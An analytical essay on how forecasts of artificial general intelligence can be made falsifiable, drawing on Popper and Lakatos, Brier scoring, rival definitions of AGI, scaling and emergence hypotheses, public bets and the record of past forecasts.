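The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule out some possible observation. His criterion depends on an asymmetry between proof and disproof. As Velthoven and Marcus explain in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy* (2024), no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. A claim that something exists is easier to prove than to disprove. One black swan proves that black swans exist, but a search that finds none proves little, because there may be one where nobody has looked.

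The forecast "AGI will come," like the claim that black swans exist, can be proved but not refuted, because however many years pass without AGI, it could still arrive later. The forecast "AGI will come by the end of 2027" sets a deadline, so it would be refuted if 2028 began without AGI. But this requires a test that people agree on for whether AGI has arrived.

Popper accepted that a claim nobody can refute may still be meaningful and even true. "AGI will come" may well be true, but because it gives no date, nobody could ever show that it was wrong. "AGI will come by 2100" is falsifiable, but few of the people deciding today whether to believe it will see the result, so a forecaster who gives a distant date should also say what they expect to happen sooner.

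### Blaming something else

Even when a forecast has a date and a test, its failure rarely refutes the underlying theory outright. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists derive predictions from a theory and other assumptions, such as those about their instruments. If a prediction fails, they know only that at least one of these is wrong. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI by the end of 2027 because they believe developers will have ten times as much compute by then and that this will be enough. If the year ends without AGI, the forecaster can keep the theory that scale produces general intelligence and blame a shortage of chips, a new law or a badly designed test, any of which might really be the cause.

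The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists may protect a theory in this way, but he called a series of revisions progressive only if they lead to new predictions, some of which come true. He called them degenerating if they only rescue the theory from its failures. For example, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated the planet's position, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of it. Mercury strayed too, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it. Vulcan was still a respectable idea because astronomers knew where to look for it. If its defenders had decided that it was invisible, they would only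 have been rescuing the theory.

A forecaster who blames a missed date on a shortage of chips can make a new, falsifiable prediction that the first model trained with the originally expected compute will pass the test. The forecaster could instead say that AGI will take two years longer than first predicted. That is falsifiable too, but if the forecaster moves the date every time it passes, the theory behind the dates is never tested.

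Forecasters can limit their excuses by stating their assumptions beforehand, as in "if compute grows tenfold by the middle of 2027, AGI will arrive by the end of that year". If compute grows less than that, the forecast is void rather than wrong. But the condition has to be as easy to check as the prediction, because a vague one like "barring major disruption" would excuse almost any failure.

### Scoring a probability

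Many forecasts of AGI are probabilities, and no single outcome can refute a probability between zero and one. Popper knew this was a problem for his falsifiability criterion, and he thought scientists should treat extremely improbable outcomes as though the theory had forbidden them. This rule would reject a forecast that gave AGI by 2027 a 99.99 percent chance if AGI did not arrive by then, but it does not help with a forecast of 50 percent.

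Such a forecast can still earn a score. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is usually given as

$$\text{score} = (p - o)^2$$

where p is the stated probability and o is one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but states p. The score she should expect, on average, is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

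The last term doesn't depend on what she says, and the term before it is smallest when p equals q. So she does best by saying what she believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Other reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between p and the outcome, someone who believed 30 percent would do best by saying zero.

Now suppose that forecaster A gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by some date, and forecaster B gives it 5 percent.

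| | Stated probability | Score if AGI does not arrive | Score if AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

A gets 0.25 either way, as does anyone who answers 50 percent to every question, so A's score on its own is uninformative. If AGI doesn't arrive, B's score is a hundred times better than A's, but that ratio greatly exaggerates how much anyone has learned. Someone who trusted both models equally beforehand should ask how probable each had made the outcome. A's model gave non-arrival a probability of 0.5 and B's gave it 0.95, so the share of trust that A's model now deserves is

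$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.34$$

A's share falls only modestly, from 50 to 34 percent, because A gave arrival and non-arrival equal chances. Arrival would have been much stronger evidence, raising A's share to about 91 percent.

More forecasts would separate the two further. Suppose A gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in each new year and B gives it 5 percent. If AGI does not arrive, A's share falls to about 13 percent after three years and 4 percent after five. A run of missed dates is therefore strong evidence against a forecaster who was unsure, even though a single missed date is weak evidence.

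Strict followers of Popper would object to this use of probability. Velthoven and Marcus defend Popper's view that seeing another white swan does not make it any more probable that all swans are white. But the calculation compares how well two models predicted the same event. It doesn't require anyone to believe that either model is probably true, and both could be badly wrong.

### What would count as AGI

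Calculating any of these scores requires deciding whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that this definition leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Suppose a system outperformed people at all computer work but no manual work. Whether it was AGI could depend on whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and the answer might differ between Switzerland and Bangladesh.

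Surveys of researchers use other definitions. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. The 69-year gap is odd because a machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job. The wording of the questions probably explains more of the gap than the reason Sarma and colleagues suggest, which is that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. Respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. Sarma and colleagues are also inconsistent about the 2047 event, which they elsewhere describe as machines doing most professions at least as well as a typical human, a much lower standard.

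Forecasting platforms have to settle their questions, so they write longer definitions. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* lists four tests that a single, unified system must pass.

1. It reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation, at the standard of an existing competition.
2. It scores at least 90 percent on questions that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
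3. It beats three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, working from images of the pages.
4. It learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A credible statement from the developers is enough to settle the question. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses decide by majority vote. These rules are far more precise than the charter, but they still leave room for argument. For example, they require that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than that, and developers rarely publish what their data contain, so a system could have all the required abilities and still fail this condition.

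Metaculus has since renamed the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The new name makes little difference, because forecasters are predicting when a system will pass the four tests. A stricter question, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires a system to pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who try to identify it as an AI. The system must also average 90 percent on MMLU and be able to assemble a model Ferrari from instructions. Sarma and colleagues note that any platform has to narrow AGI to something it can verify, and that narrower targets are easier to reach. They suspect that this makes platform forecasts earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

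Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to combine breadth with measurement. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapted tests that psychologists use on people and grouped them into ten abilities, each worth 10 percent:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
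- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving memories accurately
- vision
- hearing
- speed

A system is AGI if it scores 100 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

The equal weights are arbitrary, but they affect only how far away AGI appears to be, not whether it has arrived, because a score of 100 percent requires full marks in everything. The choice of abilities matters more. The test of speed includes how quickly and accurately a system can move a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, so a system that surpassed people in every other respect could fail to qualify as AGI because it moved the pointer too slowly or inaccurately. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge.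 They say they are defining human-level AI, not AI that could run an economy, so a system could meet their definition without meeting OpenAI's.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that AGI already existed. They used a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. As Johnson reports for the University of California, they described three levels of evidence. The lowest is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any people achieve. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that nobody demands more of a person before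 crediting them with general intelligence. In one Turing test, people had taken GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time.

A forecast of AGI needs a threshold, even an arbitrary one, and the models of February 2026 meet some of the thresholds that people have proposed but not others. The comment doesn't offer a threshold. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its statement that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. That is a fair point about the concept, since people recognise tall men without agreeing on a minimum height.

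| Definition | Were the best models of February 2026 AGI? | Deciding consideration |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* comment | Yes | Expert-level results in several fields |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Nobody had compared them with people across most paid work |
| Machines better at every task | No | They could not do most physical tasks |
| Full automation of labour | No | Plumbers, nurses and many others still had work that no machine could do |
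| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Arguable | The limit on SAT exams in the training data |
| Metaculus, stricter question | No | No system was known to have met all the criteria, and the question was still open in March |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Almost certainly not | GPT-5 had recently scored zero for storing new memories |

If forecaster B had given AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving by the end of that month, B would have scored 0.9025 under the comment's definition and 0.0025 under the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues. The scores could differ this much even if the two judges agreed on every fact about the models.

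Some critics accused the comment of changing the definition of AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations rather than high scores on tests that developers can train for. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment treats general intelligence and AGI as if they were the same. The philosopher Daniel Story, writing below the Daily Nous article, noticed that the comment's own standard shifts, because it defines AGI by what humans can do but calls it bias to expect a machine to have bodily skills, which humans also have.

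Autonomy is the clearest example of a requirement that has changed. The comment concedes that language models do not form goals independently, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. An oracle might be intelligent, but it could not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also offer evidence that the models fall short of the older standard. They say that language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set tasks and check the results. Experiments can test these claims, although Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't say how much improvement would satisfy them. They also cite an estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, but this is less relevant because an ability can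 exist long before it affects the economy. Sarma and colleagues give the example of American factories, where the gains from electricity came two to four decades after the first factories adopted it.

Part of the case made by Quattrociocchi and colleagues has aged quickly. They discounted AI proofs of open problems in mathematics partly because some of those problems were obscure. The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November, is not obscure, and the newsletter Understanding AI called it the most famous problem in mathematics. The proof would also count towards the comment's highest level of evidence. It doesn't show that the same systems are reliable outside mathematics, which is their main demand.

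A deeper objection is that performance can't establish intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also responding at Daily Nous, imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. The table would pass any test by typed conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that engineers built language models to produce text like a person's, so it is circular to treat such text as a sign of a mind.

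Salvaggio's argument is good against the Turing test but weaker against the rest of the evidence. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how human it sounds, and Salvaggio accepts that a program either runs or doesn't. Maudlin's argument is sound, but it is about intelligence, and most definitions of AGI used in forecasting are about performance. If his table could somehow do most of the world's paid work, a forecast based on performance would have come true, regardless of how the table did it.

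*AI and the human mind*, Vannacci's (2026) letter to *Nature*, was the most demanding reply. He writes that training models to predict tokens is already a sufficient explanation of what language models do. To establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's cognitive behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone".

This standard can be read in two ways, and neither gives a useful test. If the mechanism includes every calculation the network performs, it accounts for everything the network does. Only strong emergence could then meet the standard, so no performance by any computer program would count as evidence of AGI. If the mechanism is only the general fact that training improves prediction, the standard is far too low. A small transformer that adds numbers by rotating around a circle would meet it, because that general fact doesn't explain the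 method, but a network that can only add is not AGI. Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle, but he does not describe an observation that would persuade him it had arrived.

### A declaration without a test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* concluded, as Popper would have, that nobody can refute a claim of AGI as long as AGI is a feeling. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

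OpenAI has had more precise definitions available. Under its 2023 contract with Microsoft, AGI reportedly meant systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that the two companies rewrote the deal in April 2026 so that payments no longer depended on technological progress. It also notes that the launch materials for Astra gave no result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from 44 occupations. A high score would not have proved that Astra was AGI, because the tasks are much shorter than a job, but GDPval is closer to the charter's definition than any other OpenAI test.

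Critics can shift their definitions too. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* counts Astra as AGI under the consultancy's own definition. It criticizes Gary Marcus, who helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, for turning instead to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. Lakatos's question applies to critics as well as forecasters, because a critic who makes the definition stricter after each success is protecting a theory in the same way as a forecaster who postpones the date after each failure.

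Even a forecast of a numerical score can be ambiguous if it doesn't specify how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar, game-like environment without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 99.9 percent when the software kept its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7 percent in the standard version, which deletes that reasoning after every move. Someone who had predicted a score of 90 percent by the end of 2026 would be right or wrong depending on which version was used. The test's makers say that neither result would prove AGI, because the environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

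A forecast that avoided most of these problems might give a 30 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, a single AI system will score 100 percent under the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. It would let the system use its ordinary memory and tools but no human help. It would also name a panel with no stake in any AI company to set the questions and marking scheme beforehand and keep them secret until the test. The panel is needed because Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task, not a fixed set of questions, and let testers add the best evaluations available, so two honest testers could reach different scores. People who reject that definition could still learn from the forecast, because whether the system gets full marks doesn't depend on whether they call it AGI.

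## Whether forecasts that rest on emergence can be tested

A forecaster can attach a date and a test to any belief about AGI, even a guess, but a belief in emergence may not give a reason to choose one date over another. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that the strong scaling hypothesis, as it stands, can be tested.

### The hypothesis that can fail

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law of compute, would be easy to refute. It would be false if loss levelled off while developers kept adding compute, which many sceptics expect to happen.

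A fair test of the weak hypothesis requires its defenders to publish in advance both the exponent and the floor, which is the loss at which the curve levels off. One version of the hypothesis requires the size of the exponent to be between 0.1 and 0.35. Kaplan's group had measured about 0.05 for language models, so the best-known scaling law already contradicts this version. Hoffmann's formula puts the floor at about 1.69, so a curve that flattens just above 1.69 would confirm the formula, while one that flattens at 1.9 would count against it.

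Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also call the weak hypothesis uninteresting, since people care whether the power law for loss holds mainly because they think loss is connected to ability. This is true, but the argument that scaling leads to AGI still depends on the weak hypothesis. The blogger nost (2021) set out that argument in four premises in *larger language models may disappoint you*.

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss just by adding compute and data.
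2. The loss could fall all the way to the level set by the true randomness of text.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in its text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Models get smarter fast enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter soon.

If the loss levelled off early, premise 1 would be false and the argument would fail. The commenter nost accepted the first three premises but saw no good evidence for premise 4. According to nost, enthusiasts usually supported it only by pointing out that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. A noticeable gain in intelligence might take ten times the compute, which developers can afford, or 10^100 times, which they never will. Most of the important abilities might even depend on the final reduction in loss, which could be too small to measure.

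### The case against the strong hypothesis

Some researchers who had worked on scaling laws, like the critics, separate the strong hypothesis from the weak one. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which Kaplan and other such researchers helped write, describes the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable specific abilities as paradoxical.

The reasoning of Rushing and Gomez-Lavin can be put as follows.

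1. A testable hypothesis has to rule out some possible observation.
2. The strong hypothesis does not specify which abilities will appear, or at what loss or date.
3. An apparent jump in ability may come from the choice of metric.
4. A test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a machine.
5. So the strong hypothesis is not testable in its present form.

Premise 1 is Popper's criterion. Premise 2 is true of the hypothesis as people usually state it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the hypothesis's appeal to unpredictability "an empty check". They contrast the hypothesis with work in cognitive science, where some researchers also describe abilities such as decision-making as emergent. Those researchers start with abilities that people are known to have and disagree about what produces them, so they can test their theories against those abilities.

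However, premise 2 does not specify whether the hypothesis covers all new abilities or only some. The claim that nobody can predict any new ability is falsifiable, and Snell's group has come close to refuting it by predicting where scores on several benchmarks would start to rise sharply. Defenders of the strong hypothesis usually need only the claim that some new abilities will be unpredictable. That claim is almost impossible to refute, because researchers might still miss the next ability no matter how many they predict.

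Premise 3 does not support the conclusion. Schaeffer's group tested claims of emergence by rescoring particular tasks, and some of the claims failed because the reported jumps disappeared. The choice of metric makes evidence for a jump harder to interpret, but evidence can still count against the hypothesis. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin sensibly suggest using a mix of strict and graded metrics and registering predictions before the experiment.

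*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) defines emergence precisely enough to test. It uses PassUntil, the technique for measuring very low success rates, and derives a curve from the scaling law for loss for how the success rate on a task should grow. An ability is emergent only if its success rate grows faster than this curve. The paper also proves that if each step of a long task follows such a curve, success on the whole task grows more slowly than the curve, so the number of steps cannot explain the faster growth. Even with PassUntil, some abilities remained hard to predict.

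Premise 4 raises a deeper problem about what tests measure. People's scores on different reasoning tests correlate, which is one reason psychologists think the tests measure something in common. Commentators had credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 with an IQ of 100, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider these figures meaningless because the models' results lack the correlations that would justify them. They make a similar point about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. Apes' results on different tests of it correlate, and living among rivals and partners explains why apes would need it, but nobody has a comparable account of what a language model's abilities are for. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin don't infer that models lack intelligence, since a property can exist before anyone is able to measure it.

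This objection is serious for a forecast that models will acquire "theory of mind" or "general intelligence", but much less so for a forecast about a named task. Whether a proof checker accepts a proof doesn't depend on what IQ tests measure. However, a model may fail a named task because it has misunderstood what to do. nost pointed out that GPT-3, with examples in its prompt, did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either scale had added very little or the prompts failed to show much of what GPT-3 could do. A low score can therefore make a correct forecast look wrong, so the forecaster should specify in advance how testers will try to bring out the ability.

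### Betting on a list

Someone who expects emergence can make a testable forecast without saying which ability will appear next. For example, they could predict that at least three of ten listed abilities will appear by 2028, even if nobody can predict any particular one. Insurers similarly predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

People have made bets of this kind. Marcus (2022) offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet in which AGI would count as achieved only if AI met at least three of five benchmarks. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, published the same year, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven events would happen by January 1, 2026. The events included a score above 80 percent on every MMLU subject, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could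 reliably wash dishes and put them away. Barnett and Besiroglu both conceded in 2023, at least two years before the deadline.

The ten requirements that Forrester criticised Marcus for using come from Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024). Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. One is to follow the plot of an unfamiliar film, and another is to make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Marcus and Brundage suggested a limit of about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work per task, and agreed to let a panel of judges decide. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even on average. The bet is testable, although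 the judges could easily disagree about what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber".

A list of abilities does not necessarily make the result easier to predict. Suppose that each of ten abilities has a 30 percent chance of appearing by the deadline. If they are independent, the chance that at least one appears is 97 percent, and the chance that at least three do is 62 percent. If they all depend on the same advance and arrive together, the chance of getting at least one is only 30 percent, the same as the chance of getting all ten. Anyone who expects general intelligence to emerge should expect many abilities to arrive together, so a list makes their claim testable but does not make the result much easier to predict.

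The choice of abilities also determines what the bet can show. One of the two men who conceded later wrote that anyone familiar with the benchmarks could probably have seen that their predictions were poor, since MMLU scores were already rising quickly. Their concession is therefore better evidence for extrapolating trends than for emergence. A list meant to test emergence would contain only abilities on which current models perform no better than chance and show no progress even on a graded metric.

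### Unpredictable by which method

In machine learning, an "unpredictable" ability is usually one that nobody could have predicted from smaller models' scores. Predictions from other evidence might still have worked, as they did when Snell's group fine-tuned weak models and when Howe tracked a component inside small networks. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that researchers might one day find loss thresholds for whole classes of ability, such as strategic planning, and so know roughly when to expect those abilities during training.

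The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as they grew. Graphs of accuracy against model size would not have predicted this jump, but anyone could have discovered it by trying the prompt. The report cautions that researchers cannot yet tell whether new methods will make such jumps easier to forecast.

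Havlík is more pessimistic and thinks that training a network is probably the only way to find out what it can do. The thresholds Snell's group predicted are evidence against this, at least for abilities someone has already named. Howe complains that earlier research on warning signs never scored a real forecast. Scoring one would mean stating in advance when an ability will arrive, and counting the false alarms in networks where it never does.

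If any of these methods works, forecasts become more reliable but no longer rest on emergence. An ability that a researcher can predict from measurements of a fine-tuned model is not unpredictable in the sense that the strong hypothesis requires. Nor can anyone derive a date from unpredictability alone, so a forecast that gives a date must base it on something else.

### Which forecasters rely on emergence

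The writer Gwern described a strong scaling hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about GPT-3. On this view, once developers have a design that scales, they can simply train larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge". Gwern's weak hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind, is that researchers must invent the right algorithms for AGI piece by piece and then scale up each piece. This differs from the weak hypothesis that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe.

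Gwern estimated that a thousand times more compute would lower GPT-3's loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. In an imaginary dialogue, Gwern answered "I don't know" when asked what a model would learn as its loss fell, and did not know of anyone who did. The dates in the essay come from the roboticist Hans Moravec's old projections of the cost of computing, which put the first systems approaching human level in the 2020s. So Gwern used emergence to argue that scaling could produce AGI, and a hardware trend to suggest when.

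Some writers who expect sudden jumps decline to give a date. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that something like ChatGPT looked decades away in 2021. It also notes that forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI won gold in July of that year. It concludes that the next jump might take ten years or come tomorrow. Nobody can refute that conclusion, but it avoids a precision that forecasts based on emergence cannot have.

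The best-known forecasts of AGI in 2027 have a different basis. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the same organisation, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast an AI researcher so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all think this AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

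Their simpler models extend measured or reported trends:

- Models' "research taste", roughly their skill at choosing which experiments to run, would reach the required level by the end of 2027 if it kept improving in a straight line at its recent rate.
- Workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up point to mid-2028, if the speed-up grows exponentially.
- The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation points to late 2027.

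These trends might not continue, and workers may overestimate how much AI helps them. But none of the three extrapolations requires an ability that today's models show no sign of, and new measurements can count against the forecast long before its deadline. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic counted against the group's previous model, whose most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November 2026. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection to the strong hypothesis does not apply to this forecast.

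The compute-based models that Sarma and colleagues describe use trends in chips and investment to project when developers will have a given amount of compute. To get a date for AGI, a forecaster must also assume how much compute is enough. If the only reason for choosing that amount is a belief that general intelligence will emerge around there, that part of the forecast rests on emergence, even though the compute projection is based on measured trends. Surveys and prediction markets are harder to classify because they combine the answers of people who may have different reasons.

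### Why unpredictability cuts both ways

If nobody can tell from today's models what larger ones will be able to do, nobody can be confident on that basis that AGI will arrive soon, or that it won't. Suppose, for example, that compute grows tenfold every two years and that AGI will appear at some unknown amount of compute. An enthusiast thinks it will take one to three more tenfold increases, with every amount in that range equally likely, while a sceptic thinks it will take eight to ten.

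| Tenfold increases needed | When AGI arrives | Chance within four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (enthusiast) | In 2 to 6 years | 50% |
| 8 to 10 (sceptic) | In 16 to 20 years | 0% |
| 1 to 10 | In 2 to 20 years | 11% |
| 1 to 100 | In 2 to 200 years | 1% |

If the enthusiast and the sceptic both admit that the threshold could be anywhere from one to ten, their estimates both become 11 percent, down from 50 for the enthusiast and up from zero for the sceptic. They have the same reason to change their minds, because neither had any evidence for a narrow range. But unpredictability doesn't justify a range of one to ten either. With a range of one to 100, the chance drops to about 1 percent, so a forecaster who appeals to ignorance still has to justify the range they use.

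nost gives an example of a confident denial. The 2021 post predicted that larger language models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. (By the time it appeared, nost no longer endorsed all of it.) Language models have since reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the prediction about reasoning looks badly wrong. A defender could say that the credit belongs to new kinds of training and not to size. The post doesn't say whether a model with such training counts as a "larger language model", or what would count as a new way of being smart, so the denial is as hard to test as the strong hypothesis. nost was right that the enthusiasts had little evidence about how quickly abilities would come, but that lack of evidence was no reason to expect that they wouldn't.

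Forethought's *Broad Timelines* similarly argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down dates in general and that people should plan for this uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for a range of futures and deciding in advance which developments should prompt a rethink, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own.

The symmetry holds only between people whose forecasts rest on emergence alone. Someone with a well-measured trend, or a good argument that a certain kind of system cannot do a certain kind of task, may be justified in forecasting a narrower range of dates.

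### A forecast from emergence that could fail

Someone other than the forecaster can make a vague forecast testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls for more precision and intermediate steps. The post therefore defines "powerful AI" precisely enough that the prediction can be proved true or false, and gives it around a 6 percent chance of coming true.

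A forecast based on emergence can be repaired in the same way. Suppose that a developer of openly available models has trained several sizes on the same mix of text, the largest with 10^24 operations, and that none of them can work out the grammar of an invented language from examples. Using Hoffmann's formula and 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest model would have a loss of about 1.92. A model trained with ten times the compute would have a loss of about 1.85. Someone who expects the ability to emerge between those two points could publish this forecast:

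- Ability: after reading 40 sentences in an invented language with their English translations, the model can translate a new English sentence into that language without using tools.
- Test: an independent linguist writes 1,000 puzzles, each with a different language and one correct answer about ten tokens long, and keeps them secret until the model is finished. Every prompt includes the same three solved puzzles, so that the model knows what to do.
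- Strict metric: the model gets at least 30 percent of the answers exactly right.
- Graded metric: the model gives the correct tokens an average probability of at least 0.90.
- Loss threshold: 1.85, measured on the same sample of text and with the same tokenizer as for the smaller models.
- Date: the developer finishes a model that reaches this loss by December 31, 2027.
- Refutation: a model reaches the loss threshold by that date but misses the target on either metric.

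The forecaster also has to publish a prediction extrapolated from the smaller models' results. Suppose their average probability has been rising slowly and would reach 0.62 at a loss of 1.85 if the trend continued. If errors are independent, a model at that level would get 0.62^10 of the answers exactly right, which is less than 1 percent. Someone who expects smooth progress would therefore predict that the new model will miss both targets by a wide margin. If the extrapolated probability were 0.90, hitting the targets would not be evidence of emergence.

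If no model reaches a loss of 1.85 by the deadline, the forecaster was wrong about the developer's progress, and the claim about emergence remains untested. A single training run might also fail through bad luck, as many did when Zhao's group trained small networks repeatedly. A cautious forecaster could allow for this by giving the forecast a 70 percent chance, which would result in a Brier score of 0.49 if the model reaches the threshold but misses a target.

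The strongest commercial models may already be able to solve these puzzles, but outsiders could not check a forecast about those models' loss unless the developers published the loss figures. To test a forecast of imminent AGI this way, the forecaster would have to list many such abilities, all beyond current models, and say in advance how many must appear.

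## How dated forecasts of AGI have fared

Forecasters have been predicting dates for human-level AI for about 60 years, and some of those dates have passed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. The forecast had a deadline and a demanding test, and it failed. By 1985, computers could process a payroll and play decent chess, but no machine could clean a hotel room or follow an ordinary conversation.

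Elon Musk missed a date more recently. In April 2024, he said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, or at least within two years. He named no test, so a defender could argue over what "smarter" meant. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in March 2026 the company's agents completed only 23 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

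These failures are only weak evidence against forecasts that use other methods. Simon had little more than a handful of early programs to extrapolate from, whereas today's forecasters have years of measurements.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by the end of June 2022 and about 50 percent by the middle of 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50 percent by the end of June 2022, three years earlier than they had predicted.

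AI researchers have also moved their forecasts earlier. Katja Grace and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 expert surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

It is too early to call the 2022 estimate wrong, because its date was 2060. But a change of 13 years in one year suggests that the estimate was never very solid. A forecaster who expects her date to keep moving earlier should move it now, so a good forecast ought to be about as likely to move later as earlier. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved earlier, and they argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. The methods are not very independent, though, since the people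 who use them read the same benchmark results and one another's forecasts.

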